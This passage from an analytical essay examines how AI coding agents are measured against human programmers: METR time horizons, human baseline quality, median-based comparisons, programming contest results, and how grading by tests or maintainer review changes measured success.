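The agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. On METR's main suite, the three agents had 50 per cent time horizons of about 9, 29 and 39 minutes. Going by the maintainers' times, GPT-4o should have completed the five-minute issues more often than not, and o1 should usually have completed the statistical issue. But GPT-4o rarely succeeded, and o1 scored zero on the statistical issue in all five runs. Every issue took the contractors longer than any of the three horizons, so by their times the agents should mostly fail.

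Seven of the twelve averages are zero or close to it, which fits the contractors' times better. The fit is loose, though, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in every run on a task that took the contractor 69 minutes. Kwa and colleagues claim only that the results are "not inconsistent" with contractor times.

The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, or about 80 on average. This gap is fairly steady, although the ratio of the two times varies from 5 to 18. Getting to know the project may therefore take about the same time whatever the issue. If so, familiarity matters much less on long tasks. The longest issue took a maintainer 235 minutes, and an extra 80 would make a contractor only about a third slower. However, METR did not time a contractor on that issue, and four issues are too few to establish a rule. The contractor who spent 113 minutes on the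 statistical method also didn't produce a mergeable fix.

A second small sample gave a similar result. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench from which people removed unclear or uncheckable issues. Annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR gave contractors four issues from the "under 15 minutes" group, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two issues from the "one to four hours" group took the contractors between two and three hours, within the annotators' estimate.

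Converting a published time horizon into maintainers' time gives very different results depending on whether maintainers are assumed to be faster by a fixed ratio or by a fixed amount of time. Eight hours becomes 96 minutes when divided by 5 and 27 minutes when divided by 18, but 400 minutes when 80 minutes are subtracted. Even subtracting 80 minutes may be too much for METR's main suite, because METR designed those tasks to need little background knowledge.

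### Leaving out the failures

METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Suppose three contractors finish a task in 2, 3 and 5 hours and a fourth gives up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 5, or 3.1 hours. But the fourth contractor would have needed more than 8 hours, if she could have done the task at all. Counting her time as exactly 8 hours gives the fourth root of 2 × 3 × 5 × 8, or 3.9 hours, so the true average is at least 3.9 hours.

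Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for medical studies that end while some patients are still alive, handles such cases better. For the fourth attempt, it uses only the fact that the time exceeds 8 hours. Kwa and colleagues report that human times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Fitting such a curve to the four attempts gives a typical time of about 4.3 hours, a very rough estimate with only four people. METR accepts that survival analysis would increase its estimates of task length.

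Kwa and colleagues mention causes of human failure that don't apply to models, including boredom, interruptions and the pay scheme, which could make giving up worthwhile. They also left failures out because of cost, since measuring how the chance of success grows with the time allowed would take many more attempts at every task. Survival analysis assumes that people who quit had the same prospects as those who carried on, but people who are struggling probably quit more often.

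But the filter removes too many human failures. It excludes those caused by a lack of expertise, even though METR counts agent failures with the same cause. Kwa and colleagues concede that some human failures come from problems that models also face, such as tasks that require guessing.

Averaging only the successful attempts also unintentionally changes which programmers the baseline represents. Nearly everyone succeeds on short tasks, so the average covers nearly the whole group, but on many of the longer tasks fewer than half succeed, and the average covers only the contractors who were skilled or lucky enough to finish. Kwa and colleagues think the resulting underestimate of how long the longer tasks take may lead them to understate both the agents' performance and how fast it is improving.

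### Human reliability on long tasks

When Kwa and colleagues counted the contractors' failures and scored them as they score agents, the contractors' 50 per cent time horizon was about 1.5 hours. That is well below the roughly eight hours one might expect, given that METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the result artificially low because of the pay scheme, and warn against comparing it directly with a model's horizon. Taken at face value, it would mean that agents overtook these contractors some time ago. OpenAI's o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes in the same paper, and the lower bound of METR's 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 1 hour 49 minutes.

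*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the human failures should count. METR's measure requires the same success rate, usually 50 per cent, at every task length, but the curve METR fitted to its contractors' results puts their success rate at 22 per cent on 16-hour tasks. The post therefore proposes comparing an agent with people at each task length and reporting the longest task on which the agent is still more reliable.

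GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the contractors. But its success rate falls faster than theirs as tasks get longer, and the contractors become more reliable than GPT-5 once tasks exceed about 4.5 hours.

This comparison is sensible for somebody deciding whether to give a job to an agent or a contractor, but it becomes unstable as agents approach human reliability. The success rate of Opus 4.5 falls with task length almost exactly as fast as the contractors' rate, so the curves are nearly parallel and a tiny change in either one moves their crossing point a long way. The post gives a crossing point of 444 billion minutes, which is more than 800,000 years, with a warning not to take the figure literally. Under the post's alternative assumption that better-motivated people would succeed at half of the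 16-hour tasks instead of 22 per cent, the crossing point drops to 36 minutes, slightly below that of an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The main objection to the proposal is that METR's contractors were poorly motivated. They were paid for at most eight hours, which could by itself explain many failures on longer tasks. The 22 per cent would then partly measure how long people were willing to work. The post's reply is that imperfect human data are still better than a 50 per cent threshold with no known connection to human performance. By its calculation, models would overtake people at every task length in September 2026, and stronger human baselines would delay this only to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people succeeded at 80 per cent of the 16-hour tasks.

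These dates assume that both the trend and the human curve continue far beyond the data. The range from 36 minutes to 800,000 years is more informative because it shows that the result for Opus 4.5 depends almost entirely on how reliable well-motivated people would be, which METR's data are not enough to determine.

Human reliability is also hard to interpret on very long tasks. A reader of the post asked what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50 per cent chance of completing a year-long task, and whether someone who failed would still fail if given ten years. According to the post, a task can be long because it has many easy steps or because it has a few very hard ones. Most programmers could eventually finish a year of routine work, but no amount of extra time would help most of them prove a difficult theorem. A single human success rate for "year-long tasks" would mix these cases.

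### Disputes over the sample

Witkin criticises METR's human baseline in *Against the METR graph*. He notes that 140 engineers made 563 attempts, about four each, at tasks in the full HCAST collection, and that METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. He puts the number of successful attempts per task in METR's suite at around three, and calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalise to all software engineers from so few people with such similar connections. He also objects that METR paid by the hour, so slow workers earned more. If contractors worked slowly for that reason, the tasks would seem to take humans longer than they really do, and the agents would look more capable than they are.

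Witkin's figure of three successes per task is slightly low, because it divides the 286 successes by all 97 HCAST tasks, including the 21 with estimated times. The other 76 tasks average nearly four each, which is still very few, and the hard ones surely have fewer. METR says that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise its human times by about 25 per cent. If times are log-normal, the ratio of the two averages is e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. A ratio of 1.25 makes σ about 0.67, so a typical person's time differs from the median by a factor of about two. The geometric mean of three people's times would still typically be off by a factor of about 1.5, so Witkin is right that three people cannot establish how long a task takes.

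The effect of hourly pay is less clear, because the contractors also earned bonuses. By Witkin's account, success earned them half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that people spent on the task. Being the fastest earned them the full rate multiplied by the same average. For a contractor on $80 an hour and a task with an average time of four hours, this gives:

| Outcome | Total pay | Pay per hour |
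|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 2 hours and is fastest | $640 | $320 |
| Succeeds in 4 hours | $480 | $120 |
| Succeeds in 8 hours | $800 | $100 |
| Gives up after 1 hour | $80 | $80 |

Among successful attempts, the slowest earns the contractor the most in total but the least per hour. Working slowly is therefore profitable only if the contractor has no other task to move on to. METR's contractors had other tasks, so they could earn more by giving up on a hard one. The pay scheme probably increased failures more than it lengthened successes, but only an experiment with different pay could confirm this.

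One reader replied on Transformer, which published Witkin's essay, that the graph of time horizons clearly contains some information, so people should learn something from it. The reader suggested that Witkin write down predictions, for example that a different sample with different incentives would be faster, and ask METR or another group to test them. Witkin answered that people should learn nothing from the graph except that AI is getting better at software engineering, which he thinks nobody doubts.

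The same reader pointed to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. Witkin was not persuaded, because many of the human times in those comparisons are annotators' guesses and the benchmarks have many of the same faults. Witkin's reply is fair, since agreement between measurements proves little when they could all be wrong in the same way.

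His conclusion still goes too far, because errors in the baseline weaken some claims much more than others. Independent errors in individual tasks partly cancel out over a large suite, and METR's results hardly changed when it added random errors to the human times. Errors that affect every task do not cancel out; for example, contractors from METR's network may be faster than typical engineers, and newcomers are slower than maintainers. This can make a claim like "this agent has a two-hour horizon" badly wrong. But if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every agent's horizon is too, and the rate at which horizons grow stays the same.

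The error affects the growth rate only if it changes with task length. It could easily do so, since METR's employees timed the shortest tasks and contractors the longer ones. If the human times were double what they should be on tasks of more than an hour and correct on the rest, the error would remove one of the nearly 12 doublings between GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds and o3's 110 minutes. The doubling time would rise by about 9 per cent, from METR's estimate of 207 days to roughly 226. But there are only about 3.6 doublings between GPT-4o's 9 minutes and o3's 110, so losing one would remove more than a quarter of the apparent progress. Witkin's criticism could therefore undermine the apparent acceleration since 2024, though it has little effect on the long-run trend.

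## Why the median programmer is a misleading yardstick

Testers can improve a human baseline by hiring more programmers and paying them better, but they still have to summarise people who can do different things. They often use the median, the middle score when all the scores are ranked. Beating the median programmer usually doesn't mean that an agent can do whatever an ordinary programmer can, although many readers assume it does. This is true even if the sample is large and every score is accurate.

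### What "median" can mean

Most literally, the median programmer is the *person with the middle total score* when everyone is given the same tasks and scored on how many they complete. This is a real person who completed a particular set of tasks. METR's data on HCAST contain no such person, because each engineer attempted only a few of the tasks.

Testers can instead take the *middle result on each task*. If the tasks are pass-or-fail, the middle result is a pass whenever more than half of the people pass. Together, these results describe a composite programmer who may not resemble any real one. They also lose a lot of information, since a task that 49 per cent of people can do counts as a failure, just like a task that nobody can do. METR's human times are close to this kind of median, because the geometric mean of log-normal times estimates the middle time.

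In public debate, the median programmer is often an imagined typical worker whom nobody has tested. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, points out that benchmarks compare AI with actual people, while arguments about replacing people tend to compare it with an idealised professional. In his medical example, Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 questions that physicians had already answered on a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22 per cent of the physicians'. The physicians' answers averaged 52 words, and one told a worried patient to stop googling. Few people picture that doctor when they read that AI outperforms doctors, but a quick reply on a free forum is also poor evidence of how the same doctor works in her surgery.

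### The premise about difficulty

The usual inference from a median runs as follows:

1. The agent's total score is higher than the median person's.
2. People and agents find the same tasks hard, in the same order.
3. Therefore the agent can do whatever the median person can do.

If the second premise is exactly true, testers can order the tasks from easiest to hardest so that every person and agent completes all the tasks up to some point and none beyond it. A person who completed 40 tasks must then have completed the 40 easiest, and an agent that completed 50 must have completed those and ten more, so the conclusion follows.

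If the premise is false, a total is only a count. On a test of *n* tasks, an agent that completes *a* of them and a person who completes *m* must have at least

*a* + *m* − *n*

tasks in common, or none if this number is negative. On a test of 100 tasks, take a median person who completes 60 and an agent that completes 70. They have at least 30 tasks in common, so the agent could fail half of what the person can do. With totals of 45 and 50, they might have no tasks in common at all.

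The same formula shows when the premise is unnecessary. An agent that completes 95 of the 100 tasks fails only five, so it must complete at least 55 of the person's 60, regardless of which tasks either of them finds hard. The premise therefore matters most when scores are in the middle of the range, as they often are when an agent first overtakes the median person.

### Twelve tasks and five programmers

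An imaginary test makes the problem concrete. It has two common tasks, such as renaming a function, which all five programmers can do. The other ten tasks belong to five specialities, two to each, and each programmer can do only the two in her own speciality. The table gives the number of tasks that each programmer and two imaginary agents complete:

| | Common | Databases | Graphics | Networks | Security | Statistics | Total |
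|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Carla | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Dev | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Eva | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Agent Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The median programmer completes 4 of the 12 tasks. Taking the median separately for each task gives only the two common tasks, because four of the five programmers fail each of the other ten. Together, the five programmers can do all 12.

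Agent X completes six of the 12 tasks, more than any of the five programmers, yet it fails a task that all five can do. Each programmer can do four tasks, and Agent X completes only two of them. All five programmers have the median score, so if outscoring the median programmer meant being able to do everything that programmer can do, Agent X would be able to do all 12 tasks instead of six.

Agent Y completes three tasks, fewer than any of the five programmers, but four of the five cannot do any of those three. Dev, the security specialist, can cover four tasks alone, six with another programmer, and seven with Agent Y. So although Agent Y is below the median, it would help Dev more than a second programmer would, provided he knows which tasks to give it. Agent Y also outscores the composite programmer, who completes two tasks, neither of which Agent Y can do.

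The example is extreme, since real programmers' abilities overlap much more. With more overlap, a median total would better describe what programmers can do, but it still wouldn't show which tasks an agent fails.

### Whether people and agents agree on what is hard

Some of the same tasks are difficult for both people and AI. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) answer the objection that a shared difficulty scale is wishful thinking by arguing that human and AI errors are correlated if researchers find a good measure of difficulty. They cite work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, along with METR's finding that agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer.

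A correlation is weaker than a shared order, though, and its strength depends on which tasks the researchers combine. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave 100 puzzles of five kinds to people recruited online and to three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both groups could solve the puzzles reliably, so the researchers estimated difficulty from effort, using the time people took and the number of tokens (pieces of text) each model generated while reasoning.

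Within each kind of puzzle, the ones that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models. The average correlations between people and models were 0.59 to 0.72, about the same as those between models. Over all 100 puzzles, the correlations between people and models were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32, but those between models rose to 0.76 to 0.88. The sign changes because the kinds of puzzle that were hard for people differed from those that were hard for models. Combining four numbers to make 24 took people the most effort and every model the least, while finding the shortest path through a maze took the models the most effort and people less than average.

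Many coding benchmarks, including HCAST, also mix different kinds of task. Their total scores combine the differences between tasks on which people and models disagreed in this experiment. This result may not carry over to code. Effort on puzzles that everyone can solve is also different from failure on hard ones, and thinking time and token counts are different quantities.

*LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares models that can process images with children on six cognitive tasks, found a different pattern. The tasks that were harder for the models were mostly also harder for the human participants, but the match was weaker than between two random halves of the participants. Within a task, the difficulty of individual questions matched only slightly. Compared with the models, people were better at addition and worse at fractions. People did better at mentally rotating flat shapes than solid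 ones, while the models did better with solid ones. Together, the two experiments suggest that testers can't fix the problem just by sorting tasks into familiar subjects, because the mismatch may be between subjects or within them.

Evidence from software is thinner. Published scores are mostly averages, so *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) had to infer from them which hacking exercises current models could do. One available measure of an exercise's difficulty was how long the first people to solve it took. The paper warns that a model that can solve a 40-minute exercise should not be expected to solve every shorter one. METR's repository issues include an actual case, in which no agent managed to write simple comments in ten files, the easiest issue for the maintainers.

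We can expect such surprises partly because a model can reach a correct answer by a different method than a person would. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a NeurIPS 2025 lecture, describes an experiment with visual puzzles about basic concepts such as inside and outside. When people got the answer right, they also stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for three reasoning models. In the remaining cases, the models' rule was wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended concept. Solving one such puzzle is therefore probably a better sign that a person can solve the next variant than that a model can.

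### Contest rankings and the people behind them

Programming contests rank all entrants on the same problems, so the median entrant is a real person. AlphaCode reached about that level on Codeforces in 2022. But its opponents were people who choose to solve algorithm puzzles in their free time, so the median contestant does not represent the median professional programmer.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, has a much narrower field. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports nearly 400 contestants from more than 90 countries in 2026, or about four per country. About a twelfth of contestants win gold, a sixth silver and a quarter bronze, so half win a medal and the bronze threshold is roughly the median score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming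 contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system narrowly missed bronze in 2024, at the 49th percentile, and reached the 98th a year later. The median human it failed to beat in 2024 was one of the best young programmers in her country.

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours, and they qualify for the World Finals through earlier rounds. *Oxford team takes gold medal in the Northwestern European Regional Programming Contest* (University of Oxford, 2026) describes an earlier round with 139 teams, in which an Oxford team came fourth and advanced to the next round, the Europe Championship. At the 2025 World Finals, OpenAI's system would have come first because it solved all 12 problems, which no human team did. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the remaining one on its ninth submission.

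The 2026 results are even more lopsided. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, an OpenAI system faced 12 human finalists on five algorithm problems. It solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that OpenAI also won the division for open-ended optimisation problems, although the organisers had picked a problem meant to suit people.

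Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, tested a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra model on the IOI 2026 problems before their public release. It scored 535.4 out of 600, ahead of the best contestant's 498.27. The IOI did not supervise this unofficial run, but Ficek and colleagues say they kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. Those limits don't cover how many solutions an entrant may draft. An earlier version averaged 304 points on the 2025 problems when it wrote one solution per problem, well below the gold threshold of 438.3. It reached 502 after five rounds. In each round, it wrote up to 200 candidate solutions per problem, more than any contestant could draft, and submitted ten.

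OpenAI's systems solved every problem in AtCoder's algorithm division in 2026 and at the ICPC in 2025, so they solved every problem that any human finalist did. The premise about difficulty is therefore unnecessary, at least for those contests' own problems. The IOI score of 535.4 is 64.6 points short of a perfect score, and ordinary contestants may have earned some of the missing points.

Anyone who uses a contest result to predict other work relies on the same premise. A firm may reasonably expect an IOI medallist to learn database maintenance quickly because it has seen other medallists do so. But those medallists were people, so the firm's experience with them is weak evidence about an agent.

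### How the scoring method moves the median

Even within contests, an agent can be above or below the median depending on how testers combine its results. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 past AtCoder problems in which programmers look for the best solution they can find, such as a short delivery route. It converted the model's rank on each problem into a "performance" score, usually between 0 and 3,500, then combined the scores in two ways, as a plain average and as an AtCoder rating. The rating rewards high results and hardly penalises low ones, to encourage people to take risks and enter contests they might do badly in.

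When each model wrote one solution, with a few chances to fix errors, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average performance of 832 and OpenAI's o4-mini-high had 841. By rating, Gemini was in the top 49.3 per cent of regular AtCoder entrants and o4-mini-high in the top 63.6 per cent, so only Gemini was "better than the median", even though its average performance was slightly lower. By average performance, more than 86 per cent of these entrants did better than either model.

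With four hours to refine its programs, o4-mini-high rose to the top 11.8 per cent by rating and the top 22.3 per cent by average. Imajuku and colleagues asked whether the model really matched people with similar ratings:

| | Problems with a performance of 1,600 or more | Problems with a performance of 2,400 or more |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| People with a similar rating (2,050–2,150) | 56.2% | 4.0% |

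The model reached the highest scores slightly more often than these people, but it reached a good score much less often. On that second measure it was closer to people rated between 1,600 and 1,700, whose figure was 33.9 per cent. The model's rating also depended on the choice of problems. On a subset of ten that Imajuku and colleagues picked as representative, it was only in the top 48.2 per cent.

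These models are old now, but a stronger agent's performance is uneven in the same way. In December 2025, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent won an AtCoder optimisation contest ahead of 804 people, for about $1,300. According to the Russian-language CNews report *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), the agent had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, and its overall rating would place it 66th among active users. That is still an excellent rating in a community of thousands, but someone who knew only about the win would overestimate the agent.

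### How widely programmers differ

The median is a poor summary of programmers in AtCoder's optimisation contests because most of them are not close to it. The median regular entrant has an average performance of about 1,230, based on percentiles from Imajuku and colleagues. An average of 1,520 is enough for the top 22 per cent and 1,879 for the top 7 per cent, while about 3 per cent of people are below 618. At the IOI in 2026, the threshold for gold was 361.12 out of 600. About eleven twelfths of the contestants, all national representatives, scored below that threshold, and the winner scored nearly 140 points above it.

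Individual programmers are also inconsistent. The programmers rated between 2,050 and 2,150 performed below 1,600 in 44 per cent of their contests. The person with the median total in one contest may be far from the median in the next.

Speed also varies. The times from successful human attempts at METR's tasks imply a standard deviation of about 0.67 in the logarithm of the time. If the median time for a task is one hour, the fastest tenth of these people would finish in 25 minutes or less and the slowest tenth would need at least 2 hours 20 minutes, more than five times as long. An agent that takes 50 minutes would beat the median but still take twice as long as some of the people a firm could hire.

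AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range of human performance looks large on tasks people care about. Many benchmarks leave this range out. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) lists poor representation of variation in human responses among the main shortcomings of current tests.

### What the median is good for

The median's best-known advantage is that a few extreme results hardly affect it. If four contractors finish a task in 2, 3, 5 and 40 hours, their median time is 4 hours, while their mean time is 12.5 hours, which is far from what any of them took.

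The median can also account for some failures that an ordinary average cannot include. If the fourth contractor gives up after 8 hours instead of finishing in 40, the median is still 4 hours, no matter how long she would have needed. METR could use this property on tasks that most people complete. But on the many longer tasks where fewer than half of its contractors succeeded, the median time is unknown because the middle person did not finish.

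The median is easy to explain and suits some questions about hiring. A firm choosing between an agent and its next recruit doesn't know how good the recruit will be, so the median applicant is a sensible guess. A firm that wants to clear a backlog of a thousand similar bugs, and doesn't mind which ones get fixed, cares only about how many are fixed in total, so the order of difficulty is irrelevant.

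Most jobs involve more than one kind of task. A programmer who fixes bugs may also have to release the corrected program, and someone else must do this if the agent can't. An agent can therefore fix twice as many bugs as the median applicant and still be unable to replace her.

### Other yardsticks

The alternatives lead to quite different verdicts on the two imaginary agents from the 12-task test:

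| Yardstick | Agent X (total 6) | Agent Y (total 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Median total | Above it | Below it |
| 90th-percentile total | Above it | Below it |
| Best specialist in each field | Matches none of the five | Matches none of the five |
| Whole team of five | Covers half of their tasks | Covers a quarter |
| Share of people who can do each task | Completes one task that all can do and five that one in five can | Completes three tasks that one in five can do |
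| Ability profile | 50% of common tasks, 50% of specialist tasks | No common tasks, 30% of specialist tasks |

A *named percentile*, such as the 90th percentile of AtCoder's regular entrants, sets a higher standard than the median and makes the reference population explicit. But it is still based on total scores and requires the same assumption about difficulty. In the 12-task test, it gives the same result as the median because all five programmers have the same score.

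Comparing the agent with the *best specialist* in each field is appropriate for judging whether experts are still needed. The standard depends heavily on how many people the testers try, because the best of 100 is usually better than the best of nine. The standard is also strict, since Agent X can do half of the work in every speciality without matching a single specialist.

An agent would often join or replace a *team*. In the example, a team of *k* programmers covers 2 + 2*k* tasks, so Agent X's total equals that of a pair, but any pair, unlike Agent X, can do both common tasks. Real teams also lose time to coordination, which this count ignores. Testers can also evaluate the agent as a member of the team. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate teams of people and AI instead of autonomous superhuman performance, because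 they think a focus on autonomous performance steers developers towards replacing people. Pairing Agent X with any of the five programmers would double that programmer's coverage from four tasks to eight. This does not measure whether the agent can complete a whole job autonomously, but it may be closer to what a manager wants to know.

Reporting the *share of people who can do each task* keeps the information that a median throws away. Romero and colleagues turn this share, *p*, into a level of difficulty:

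*L* = −log *p*

With logarithms to base 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. Among the five programmers, the common tasks are at level 0 and the specialist tasks at about 0.7. Now suppose the reference population is all adults, of whom 1 per cent can program as these five do and the rest fail every task. Both levels rise by 2, to 2 and about 2.7, so the gap between them stays the same. This change of population would ruin a comparison with the median, but it only shifts the levels on this scale.

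Few benchmarks have results from a group that resembles the world's population, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the missing results from those of smaller groups. When they tested this on groups with known results, their best versions had low errors. Such estimates would be harder to check for unusual coding tasks. The researchers also fit a separate scale for each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. They conclude that current AI ranks higher relative to people on knowledge than on the other scales, a difference that a single "human level" would hide.

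*Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* argues that testers should publish the whole distribution of human scores, because a single "human performance" threshold is easy to manipulate. A developer who wants a benchmark to look hard can base the threshold on above-average people, and readers then cannot tell whether a model with an unimpressive score outperformed most of the population.

An *ability profile* shows which kinds of task an agent can do, which the median does not, but it requires many tasks. If an agent completes five of ten database tasks, the 95 per cent interval for its true success rate extends roughly 30 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to 10 points takes about 100 tasks of that kind, so 12 kinds would take 1,200 tasks, several times as many as METR's suite contains. Broader categories need fewer tasks but may combine things an agent does well with things it cannot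 do, as "arithmetic" would for a model that is good at fractions and bad at addition. Publishing the result of every attempt, by both people and agents, takes almost no extra work once the tests are done, and lets readers group the tasks to suit the work they have in mind.

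## What counts as a completed task

If the grader accepts unusable work or rejects good work, the agent's success rates are wrong, and so is any ability profile or comparison with programmers based on them.

### Tests and reviewers

In *algorithmic scoring*, a program scores the work by running tests or computing a number such as speed. This is fast and cheap, and testers can reuse the program for every new agent. In *holistic grading*, a person judges whether the whole piece of work is usable. This is slow, and two reviewers may disagree, but a reviewer can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for.

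One issue in stdlib, a large JavaScript library, asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting any visible character. This takes care because a computer stores some visible characters, such as a family emoji, as several symbols joined together. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a solution that passed all 26 tests from the human author's solution, including some with emoji, Hindi and Chinese text. METR considers it functionally correct (*Research Update*, 2025).

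The library still could not have used the function as it was. The agent had not written adequate tests of its own, its documentation fell short of the project's standards, and there were formatting problems. It had also written new code to count characters, although the library already had a function for that. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix all this. The agent's function was finished by the standards of a script that somebody runs once and deletes, but not by those of a library with hundreds of contributors.

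Tests also cannot show which behavior is correct when the instructions don't specify it. In another stdlib issue, the task was to write a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. The agent's version returned the list afterwards, while the human's returned nothing. The instructions did not specify a return value and the tests did not check for one, so both versions passed.

### How much of the passing work was usable

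These examples come from a comparison that METR published in August 2025. METR gave the agent 18 issues, 15 from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing library. Human maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each one. The agent passed the human authors' tests, which it could not see, in 38 per cent of runs (±19 percentage points). METR then manually reviewed one run for each of 15 issues. Four of these runs had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was mergeable.

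All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do what the issue asked. METR estimated that fixing each solution would take 26 minutes on average.

Even if half of all passing solutions were mergeable, a sample of only four would contain no mergeable ones about 6 per cent of the time. METR's staff reviewed the solutions knowing that an agent had written the code, and they did not put any human solutions through the same review. The agent's instructions included running the project's formatting checks but not documenting the new code, so better instructions might have prevented some of the failures.

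METR (2026) dealt with most of these weaknesses in a larger study. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn (machine learning) and one each from Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (software testing). They reviewed 296 patches (code changes) that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, had written for 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes. They ignored missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

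The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- The patch did not resolve the issue, or its solution had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 4 Opus produced barely more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many issues where Sonnet's patch had failed the tests, Opus's failed only on code quality. The merge rate alone would not show this progress. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

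METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. Both figures are rough, because few SWE-bench issues take long enough to show where an agent starts to fail.

### Putting human work through the same review

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent. They rated about 85 per cent of the human patches as at least 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable. Many of the rejections therefore seem to reflect personal judgement about finishing touches. Comparing the agents with a 100 per cent acceptance rate would have counted this disagreement among reviewers against the agents.

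METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. The reasoning is that if a share *q* of a model's patches are as good as the human ones, and maintainers accept 68 per cent of such patches and none of the rest, then they accept a share of

0.68 × *q*

A model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would have a *q* of 50 per cent. Merge rates averaged 35 percentage points below the test scores before the correction and 24 points below after it. Even with the correction, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

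The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches, which gives the 68 per cent figure a 95 per cent interval of about 55 to 81. A raw merge rate of 34 per cent could become anything from 42 to 62 per cent after correction, and METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty. The human patches were also finished versions, which their programmers had mostly been able to revise after feedback, while the agents got one attempt. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work.

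The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. This matters because a reviewer who expects AI code to be bad may look harder for faults, and one who is impressed that it works at all may forgive them. The blinding was imperfect, since maintainers could have recognised code from their own projects or a model's typical style.

Raw merge rates partly reflect the standing of whoever submits the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that, in data on fixes for slow code, projects merged 41 per cent of agents' fixes and 80 per cent of humans'. Among fixes that a reviewer had approved, the rates were almost equal, at 95 and 96 per cent. Among the rest, projects merged 12 per cent of agents' fixes and 61 per cent of humans'. Most of the gap comes from code that nobody formally approved, perhaps because trusted contributors can merge their own work.

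Maintainers can also merge code that does not do what it was meant to do. The same researchers measured 30 merged agent fixes and found that 18 delivered the promised improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. The tests that agents submit with their code often do little to catch such failures. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80 per cent had weak explicit checks or none. Some faults appear only after merging. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked merged code in 182 repositories and found that agents' code needed more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review.

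### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench grades a patch with two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. Both come from the original project, whose developers wrote them to check one particular solution, so a different solution can be correct and still fail.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or 82 problems:

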